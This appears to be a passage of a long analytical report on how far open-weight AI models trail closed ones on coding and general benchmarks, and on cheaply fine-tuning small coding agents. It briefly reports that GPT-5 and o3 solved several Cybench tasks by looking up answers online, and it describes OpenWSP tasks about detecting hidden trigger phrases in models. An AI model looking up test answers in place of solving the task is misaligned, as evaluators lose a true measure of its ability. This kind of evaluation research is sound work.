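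With the same lead, the gap in success rates depends on how easy the task is. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, the predicted rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 39%. If GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, the predicted rate is 88%. A test made up mostly of easy tasks would therefore show fairly similar scores, even though GPT-5.5 is far more likely to succeed on hard ones.

Benchmark averages also understate the odds ratio between the two models. Suppose GPT-5.5 had a 99% chance of solving each task in half of a test and a 50% chance on each of the rest. It would average about 75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with odds of success 14 times lower on every task, would average about 47%. Calculated from those averages, the odds ratio would be only about 3 to 1. This probably helps explain why the two models' PortBench scores, 78% and 44%, give a ratio of only 4.5 to 1.

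The 460-point figure combines five fields, which CAISI weighted equally in May: security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in abstract reasoning and security. For choosing a coding agent, the two software scores are more relevant than the combined one.

The one-parameter model also assumes that a single ability explains every result, so the more capable of two AI models should score higher on every kind of task. CAISI's own software tests contradict this. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench, and both differences are larger than chance would normally produce. The combined score is still a useful summary, but it hides the models' different strengths.

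On the combined scale, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, a closed model about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had appeared to match closed models only about two months older. In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025.

### Contamination or unfamiliar work?

Contamination could explain why open-weight models look relatively better on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench only if they had memorised more of SWE-bench Verified than GPT-5.5 did, and CAISI presents no direct evidence of that. The fixes for SWE-bench Verified are public, so every model in the table has had the chance to learn from them, whereas a developer could train on PortBench's tasks only if they had leaked.

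Closed models have sometimes exploited public answers. CAISI read agents' records on Cybench, a public set of 40 security tasks, and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. Looking up answers is different from memorising them in training, and the models are old, but these findings give no reason to think that open-weight models benefit more from public answers.

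Contamination could also favour closed models, though this is a smaller worry. CAISI has to send PortBench tasks to an outside service to test a closed model, whereas it tests open-weight models on its own servers. A closed model's developer could therefore, in principle, learn what the tasks look like. However, the hidden test cases need not leave CAISI, and there is no sign that any developer has trained on the rest of the task material.

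Developers may also have tuned their models to familiar types of work. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, argue that much recent progress is in areas that developers explicitly train and test for, such as mathematics and programming in popular languages. Fixing a reported bug in a Python project is a very familiar task, while translating a whole tool into another language is probably less familiar and may take longer. If this explanation is right, a 75% score on SWE-bench Verified is a fair measure of bug-fixing but a poor guide to other work. A company that mainly wants bugs fixed could then largely trust the public score, which it couldn't do if the model had memorised the answers.

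CAISI's results cannot separate these two explanations, because PortBench is unpublished and also has different tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A cleaner experiment would test GLM-5.2 on new, unpublished bug reports from the same sort of Python project. If it still solved about 75%, contamination would be an unlikely cause.

Results on other private tests suggest that keeping tasks private does not necessarily produce a wide gap between open-weight and closed models. FrontierCode 1.1 also has private tasks, and in October Kimi K3 was only about ten points behind the leading closed model on it. Private tasks can be hard for closed models too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as calculating taxes and migrating customers, from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The leading agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%.

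The familiarity explanation seems more likely, since it can account for the large drops of both Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight models. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 dropped so little. OpenAI may have built a model that handles unfamiliar work better, or may have trained it on many tasks that resemble porting.

### Could CAISI's set-up be to blame?

CAISI stops each run when it has used a fixed budget of weighted tokens, which is 1 million on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts as 1, and each new token it reads counts as 0.23. Every input token also adds 0.02 each time the harness sends it, including when the harness resends the conversation at each step. For example, if an agent wrote 300,000 tokens and read 400,000 new ones, and resending brought total input to 20 million, the run would use 300,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 792,000 weighted tokens,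 most of the PortBench budget.

Giving every model the same token budget penalises those that write at length, as some open-weight models do. In Moreira and Lumburovska's tests of a different skill, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as many tokens per run as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Equal budgets also don't account for price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the tests for which CAISI compared costs, and a user of a cheap model might be willing to let it work for longer. CAISI does not report how many PortBench runs hit the limit, so the size of the budget's effect on the results is unknown.

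The basic harness is a weaker objection. CAISI says that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and token budgets. But all the models were tested under the same conditions. Even if a better harness raised the open-weight models' scores by the six to nine points that Hu and colleagues measured on ProgramBench, and didn't raise GPT-5.5's at all, the PortBench gap would still be more than 25 points. Closed models that are tuned to their makers' own harnesses may also lose more than open-weight models do when tested on a common one.

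CAISI might also have run an open-weight model incorrectly, since a wrong setting can worsen a model's output without causing an obvious error. To guard against this, it used the developers' recommended settings and repeated some of their published tests. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. These results are good evidence that the models were working properly on single questions, but weaker evidence about long coding runs, where a fault in handling tool calls could spoil the work without affecting single-question tests.

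### A government test that outsiders cannot check

CAISI, or at least its political superiors, has an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

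CAISI keeps PortBench secret to protect it from contamination, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it for any faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but its July assessment still did not give the number of tools in the test or the languages it covers.

CAISI's main reply is that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Doing so rules out running many tests and publishing only the nine least flattering to DeepSeek. It doesn't show that PortBench is a good test, or that porting command-line tools deserves so much weight in a judgement about software.

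Deliberate bias by CAISI against Chinese developers seems unlikely. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the American GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 26 points. On its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 behind the leading closed models, though in cybersecurity rather than general programming. An unintentional fault in the test is harder to rule out, but it would have to lower open-weight models' scores much more than GPT-5.5's to produce a gap this large.

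### Programming a model by editing its weights

In November 2026, Moreira and Lumburovska published OpenWSP, a benchmark for weight-space programming, a skill so new that developers have had little chance to train models for it. The agent must change what a neural network does by editing its weights directly. It cannot use gradients, which normally guide training by measuring how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors.

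Each of the 152 tasks gives the agent one or more small language models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and a Python session in which to study them. In most tasks, the agent can also run the small model a limited number of times to see what it does. The tasks are of three kinds:

- finding out how someone made or altered a model, for example which of two near-identical models contains a hidden trigger phrase
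- making one specific change, such as getting the model to predict "violin" after "ladder" while leaving everything else alone
- making the model better at a skill, such as writing database queries, which the benchmark then checks on questions the agent has not seen

In one successful run, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 0.00026% of a small model's weights and raised its accuracy on database queries from 34% to 97%.

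Scores run from 0, for no improvement on the baseline, to 100, for a perfect result. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 33.7 and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 29.0. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5. MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling 2 Mini all scored between 4 and 5.

This is a much wider gap than on any of the ordinary coding tests, but the open-weight models were small or mid-sized, each running on one to four Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The researchers did not test Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two smallest closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did no better than the open-weight ones. They scored 8.9 and 6.8, with margins of error that overlap with Qwen's. The results are therefore better evidence of a gap between small and large models than of one between open-weight and closed models.

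The small models failed in different ways. Excluding runs that a safety filter blocked, Claude Haiku 5.5 returned the model unchanged in 67% of the tasks that called for an edit. MiniMax-M2.7 made an edit 98% of the time, but 84% of its edits scored zero. It took as many steps as the best agents but seldom found anything that worked.

The strongest agents seem to rely heavily on trial and error. Across four skills, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 73.4 under the normal rules and 72.2 under rules that explicitly allowed it to try many edits and keep the best. When it had to design the edit by reasoning about the weights, its average fell to 37.2. With so few tasks and one run at each, these figures are only indicative. Some of the lead may come from running experiments well, a skill that would also help in ordinary programming.

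OpenWSP ran closed and open-weight models in different harnesses, a problem that CAISI avoids. The closed models ran in Claude Code or Codex, which condense long conversations automatically, while the open-weight models ran through a plain chat connection that dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long. An agent that has lost its early findings about a model's structure may well repeat work or make bad edits. Moreira and Lumburovska plan a separate, private set of 500 tasks.

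### Newer open-weight models

CAISI does not appear to have published PortBench scores for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its software results lag behind the release of open-weight models. It examined Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only security. The agencies tested the model before Moonshot AI published the weights, and they explain that the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of security tests. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September was also about security.

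The most recent open-weight model with a known PortBench score is GLM-5.2, from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the most informative one to test next, because a PortBench score would help show whether its jump on Terminal-Bench 4.0 came from better general programming ability or from practice on similar tasks.

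## How many months open models are behind

Careful estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in which tests were used and which dates were compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. Most of the estimates cover general ability, of which programming is only one part.

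### Turning a score into a date

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the usual formula: lag = D − T. D is the date the open-weight model came out, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or a higher one. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, but the formula ignores how far ahead the leader is.

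Closed models improve in jumps, so a tiny difference in an open-weight model's score can change its measured lag by months. On Epoch AI's capability scale, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November. A hypothetical open-weight model released on 23 April 2026 would have a lag of eight and a half months if it scored 149.9, counted from GPT-5's release, but only five months if it scored 150.1, counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the lag for any one model is a rough figure.

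### Kimi K3.1 Pro, day by day

Raschka applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time (the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. When Raschka did the calculation on 3 December, no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag, counted from the date of Fable 5.1's score, was 93 days.

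The model was 64 days behind when it became available to download, and by 3 December the best level of ability available for download was 93 days old. Using the model's launch as a service in late October instead would shorten the 64 days by a week or two, but nobody outside the company could download it then.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, then drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open-weight model overtook it, the lag had grown to 195 days by 4 November, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The average over those hundred days would be about 145 days, or nearly five months. Because the lag is lowest on release day, figures from that day understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

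Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. It scored 323, about the level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. A company that won't use Chinese models therefore faces a lag of nearly six months instead of three.

Raschka's older figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on the date in the title. Raschka's 93-day lag is for that same date, but on a different index.

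### Epoch AI's four-month average

Epoch AI avoids depending on any single release by averaging over many days. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale using item response theory, as CAISI does, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI did the following:

1. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
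2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.
3. It counted the days since then.

The average was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The average lag depends heavily on how Epoch AI defines "significantly better". Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in as few as 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

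Six months seems the better estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That interval overstates the lag, because GPT-5 was the leading model for more than three of those months. Four months, however, looks too short.

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis found that open-weight models had been an average of three months and 7 points behind since January 2023. The increase to four months is weak evidence that they are falling further behind, because the earlier figure covers nearly three years and the newer one covers five months. The increase is also smaller than the two-month difference between the lenient and strict rules.

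### Looking forward from the closed model

All these figures are backward-looking. They measure the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed model. Someone worried about who will soon be able to download today's strongest abilities needs the forward-looking figure, which can only be forecast until an open-weight model catches up.

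If closed models steadily gain a points a month and open-weight models steadily gain b, a score gap of G points gives a backward lag of G/a months and a forward lag of G/b months. The two lags are equal if both groups improve at the same pace, and the forward lag is longer if open-weight models improve more slowly.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked through several versions for Kimi K3 in July. The comparison is between Chinese and American models, but the leaders were the same as in a comparison of open-weight and closed ones. The table adds Raschka's figure.

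| How the lag is measured | Kimi K3's lag, months |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Intelligence Index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| Progress Index, on release of the weights (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| ECI, nearest closed models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward from Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |

The projections are the least certain figures. They assume that past trends continue and use an estimated score of 161 for Mythos Preview, converted from Anthropic's own version of the scale. Moonshot AI would reach 161 in late December 2026 on its own trend, while Chinese models as a whole would reach it in March 2027 on their slower trend. Kimi K3's ECI score of 155.5 was also preliminary, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

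scaling01 prefers the ECI because 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, and because the index takes no account of how difficult each benchmark is. These are good reasons if the question is general ability. A reader choosing a coding agent may prefer the index that leans towards agents and code, and might not care that Kimi K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on research-level mathematics.

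Developers' choice of tests can also make the lag look shorter. In Moonshot AI's launch results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The benchmarks included no tests of long documents or cybersecurity, and little mathematics. Estimates of the lag that rely on published results have the same gaps in coverage.

### Seventeen benchmarks, one threshold at a time

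A comparison from May 2026 measures the lag on each of 17 benchmarks separately, without a combined index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

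Based on about 110 such crossings, open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The threshold method gives longer lags than a release-day count. Suppose an open-weight model raises the best open score on a test from 20% to 40%. It crosses the 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% thresholds on the same day, but closed models may have passed 25% long before they reached 40%. The threshold method counts all four lags, while Raschka's method would count only the one at 40%. The threshold results are therefore more like an average over time, and closer in meaning to Epoch AI's.

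It does not explain why private tests show a longer lag than public ones. Training on public tasks or similar ones would produce that pattern, but the two sets also cover different subjects. The private set includes two tests of advanced mathematics, two of abstract puzzles and one of reading long stories. Only two of its eight benchmarks involve programming: WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and METR's task-length measurements. The public set also has two programming benchmarks, Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench. The 8-to-10-month figure therefore mostly reflects abilities other than programming.

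Several biases could make the private lag look too long:

- Testers who want to keep their tasks secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise to store no data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores.
- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, the source of both mathematics tests, and some of the abstract puzzles have passed through closed developers' services. Both could have raised closed models' scores.
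- Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

Some independent evidence supports a long lag. CAISI, which runs open-weight models itself rather than using outside hosts, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag in offensive cybersecurity was four to seven months in July and has stayed broadly the same since.

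### METR's measurements of open-weight models

METR's time horizons come closest to measuring the lag on software work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent may finish them much faster.

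In June 2025, METR published horizons for six Chinese open-weight models. The lags below are based on the closed models' horizons and release dates, which also come from METR's data. Brackets show METR's confidence intervals.

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | First closed model to reach it | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14.8 |
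| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), October 2024 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), October 2024 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | o1, December 2024 | 5.7 |

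The lag fell sharply with DeepSeek-V3 and then began to grow again. It also depends on the success rate required of the agent. At 80%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 has a horizon of under four minutes and a lag of 8.5 months, while DeepSeek-V3-0324's lag falls to 3.6 months. METR spent only about one working day getting the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so it may have overestimated these lags.

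METR has measured few open-weight models since. Its list of updates up to May 2026 includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November, then only closed models. Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was a little under an hour, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. METR says its capacity is limited and that, for open-weight models, it also has to find a host that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks.

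The horizons are uncertain, but some of the error cancels out when the lag is calculated. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affects every model equally, the date on which a closed model matched an open-weight one doesn't change. Errors that affect only the newest models do change the lag. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. This problem is likely to get worse because the strongest models fail few of the existing tasks.

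### Checking Mozilla's figure

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, which it says corresponds to a 1.74-fold difference in task length. It lists doubling times for task length of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones.

To convert a backward lag into a difference in task length, count how many times closed models' horizons double during the lag:

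ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio is 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. With 3.9 months, it is about 2.2. Mozilla's arithmetic is correct if closed models are the group that doubles every 5.5 months.

Mozilla's labels for its two doubling times are probably wrong. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which Mozilla cites as its source, the time horizons of the leading models, which are closed, have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Mozilla's 3.9 months is about 119 days, inside that interval, while its 5.5 months is about 167 days, outside it, so Mozilla may have swapped the labels for open and closed models. If so, a backward lag of 4.4 months would mean a 2.2-fold difference in task length. The 1.74-fold figure would be right only for a forward-looking lag, which depends on the open models' pace.

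The labels make a large difference to any forecast. Each month, the backward lag changes by 1 minus the ratio of the closed doubling time to the open one. With Mozilla's labels as printed, the lag shrinks by about 0.4 months every month and disappears in less than a year. With the labels swapped, it grows by about 0.3 months every month, or three and a half months a year.

The open-weight models METR measured improved quickly at first. Their best time horizon rose from 2.2 minutes to 31 minutes in less than a year, doubling about every three months. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Open-weight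 models made most of their measured progress in this easier range, so their early pace is a poor guide to what followed.

The 4.4-month estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kimi K2 Thinking's result. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours and says that open models reach that level four months later. To get from Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon of just under an hour in November 2025 to 12 hours by June, open models would have had to double their horizon about every two months, which is far shorter than either of Mozilla's doubling times. An open-weight model may have reached 12 hours by then, but METR's list shows no measurement of one that did.

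A model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so the horizon is not a sharp limit. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Mozilla implies a sharp limit when it writes that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve.

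### Closed models that nobody could use

A lag measured between public release dates excludes the time a closed model exists before its release. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one.

How far Amazon Ergo is behind depends on the date you count from. Raschka's 175 days run from the general release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, on 7 April. Counting from then gives 238 days. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. If that version was already as strong, the gap would be 280 days, or more than nine months.

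Developers of open-weight models also use their models privately before publishing them, so a fair comparison of when each side built its models would move both dates back, by amounts that are mostly unknown. scaling01 thinks American developers spend longer on safety testing before release, perhaps by a month, in which case public dates understate their lead. The public dates are the right ones for users who can only choose between released models.

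## Experiments with small fine-tuned models

In 2026, several research teams fine-tuned open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, to make them better coding agents. Nvidia achieved one of the best results, raising the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solved from under 10% to 62.2%. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a newer general-purpose model of similar size, scores 77.2% in Alibaba's own tests with no extra training. Fine-tuning now looks more useful for teaching a model a particular codebase or a rare programming language than for making a small model better at fixing bugs in general.

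### How to train a small coding agent

The usual method is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another:

1. Researchers collect software projects and tasks, such as old bug reports whose fixes are known.
2. A strong model, the teacher, attempts the tasks in a harness that records its trajectories.
3. The researchers throw out trajectories that they expect to be unhelpful, such as those in which the teacher changed no code.
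4. They train a smaller model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote at each step.

During training, the student reads a trajectory from the beginning and estimates, at each position, how likely every possible next token is. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(w) = −(1/M) Σₜ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

- w stands for the student's weights.
- xₜ is the token at position t in the trajectory, and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are all the tokens before it.
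- p(…) is the probability that a student with weights w gives to the token that actually came next.
- mₜ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't.
- M is the number of tokens that count, and Σₜ means adding up over every position.

The training loss normally includes the teacher model's reasoning and commands but not the bug report or the output of commands. The student model has to read error messages, but there is little point in training it to predict them.

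In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on 2,000 trajectories, which cut its loss on unseen trajectories from 0.91 to 0.37. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student was certain of it, and 0.69 if the student gave it a 50% chance. The drop in loss means that the typical probability the student gave to the right token rose from 40% to 69%.

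A student that learns by imitation rarely does much better than its teacher, so some projects add reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version called GRPO. The student attempts each task eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each patch that passes the hidden tests and 0 for each that doesn't. Training then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the student learns nothing from the task. One reason to begin with imitation is that a weak student that almost never succeeds would learn very slowly from reinforcement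 learning.

Running tests takes a lot of resources because every project needs its own set-up, with the right versions of the software it depends on. SWE-Gym, the first large training collection of this type, has about 2,400 real tasks from 11 Python projects, and its set-ups take up 6 terabytes. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 491 trajectories from SWE-Gym. Two later projects made their own tasks instead of relying on bug reports. SWE-smith inserted bugs into 128 projects to create 50,000 tasks, and R2E-Gym built tasks from past code changes. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 32.6% with SWE-smith's data and 34.4% with R2E-Gym's.

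### SERA: training without running tests

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released SERA in January 2026. Its method needs no tests, so it works on any project. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, had the teacher make every change twice:

1. A program picks a function from a project and one of 51 types of bug, and tells the teacher that the function has a bug of that type. The teacher looks around and changes something. The request is so vague that the teacher often tidies the code or improves its documentation instead of fixing a fault.
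2. The teacher writes a description of its change, like the one a programmer would attach when proposing a change to a project.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code, sees only the description and tries to make the same change.
4. The program compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison produces a score, r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|, where P₁ and P₂ are the sets of lines changed in the first and second patches. If the first patch changed ten lines and the second patch includes six of them, r is 0.6. The researchers call a trajectory "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1, and "hard-verified" if r is exactly 1.

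This check is crude, because it could give a score of zero to a second patch that solves the problem differently and a score of 1 to one that repeats a bad change. But when Shen and colleagues trained students on up to 7,400 trajectories, the required overlap made little difference, and students did about as well with no requirement. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.066), although with three runs per setting the experiment could easily have missed a gap of a point or two. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong trajectory teaches the student how to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. They think correct code may matter more once a student has learned those skills.

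For SERA's main model, the team didn't filter by overlap. The experiments therefore support skipping verification more than they support soft verification as a quality check, at least at this scale.

The teacher's reasoning mattered much more. A student trained on 4,200 complete trajectories scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the tool calls, the score fell to 23.0%, slightly below the 24.4% the student had scored before any training.

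The main model, SERA-32B, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B, with Z.ai's much larger open-weight GLM-4.6 as its teacher. In the team's own tests, SERA-32B scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with a 64,000-token context. Both scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 1.4 points. GLM-4.6 scored 60.8% with the 32,000-token context.

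Context length strongly affects these scores because a long run can fill the context window before the agent has finished. Mistral's Devstral-Small-2, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 50.0% with 32,000 tokens, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000. SERA-32B therefore matches Devstral only when both have a short context. The team trained SERA on trajectories of at most 32,000 tokens, which probably explains why it gained less from longer contexts.

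### What SERA cost

The paper puts the total cost at $2,000, for 40 days on one Nvidia H100 processor at $2 an hour. However, its cost appendix gives this as the cost of matching DeepSWE, an earlier model that scored 42.2%. The model that scored 49.5% cost more, about $4,300. The team trained it on 25,224 trajectories, and the appendix lists a cost of 17 cents for each, which covers generating it with GLM-4.6 on Z.ai's service and training on it. Including the teacher's first attempts, which it needed to finish before making the second ones, would bring the total to around $7,200.

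These are still small sums, and the first few dollars did the most. With a cheaper teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, the team measured how the score rose with spending:

| Trajectories | Cost with rented processors | SWE-bench Verified, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

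The first $75 added nine points, and each doubling of the budget after that added about two and a half. The team fitted the curve y = c − a·x^(−b) to these results, where y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, c is the score the curve approaches as spending grows, and a and b set how far below c it starts and how quickly it rises. The curve levels off at about 70%, well above any score the team measured. The paper also gives two inconsistent forecasts of the cost of reaching 50%, $7,000 and $23,000, for the same teacher on the same service.

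The paper's claims that SERA is 26 times cheaper than SkyRL and 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith also come from this curve. They compare the cost of reaching each rival's own score, which in both cases is well below 49.5%:

- SkyRL used reinforcement learning to reach 39.4%. It needed 4,601 processor-hours, or $9,202 at $2 an hour. The curve reaches 39.4% at $352, and 9,202 ÷ 352 is about 26.
- SWE-smith's 32.6% cost $3,395, mostly because its teacher was an expensive closed model. The curve reaches 32.6% at $60, and 3,395 ÷ 60 is about 57.

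The measured cost advantages are smaller. The cheapest SERA model that scored above 39.4% cost $560, about 1/16 of SkyRL's cost. SERA's cheapest model overall cost $75, about 1/45 of SWE-smith's cost.

A bigger problem with the SWE-smith comparison is that the two students started from different base models. SWE-smith's 32.6% came from the older Qwen 2.5, while SERA's student could already solve 24.4% of the tasks and needed only eight more points to match it. In a fairer test, the team trained the same base model on 4,776 trajectories from each method, with the same teacher. SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. SERA's data does seem better, but the test used only hard-verified trajectories, so soft verification can't explain the difference.

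### Specialising in one repository

Shen and colleagues argue that open-weight models have a natural advantage because they can be trained on a company's private code. They tested this idea on Django (a web framework), SymPy (an algebra library) and Sphinx (a documentation tool), which together supply 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

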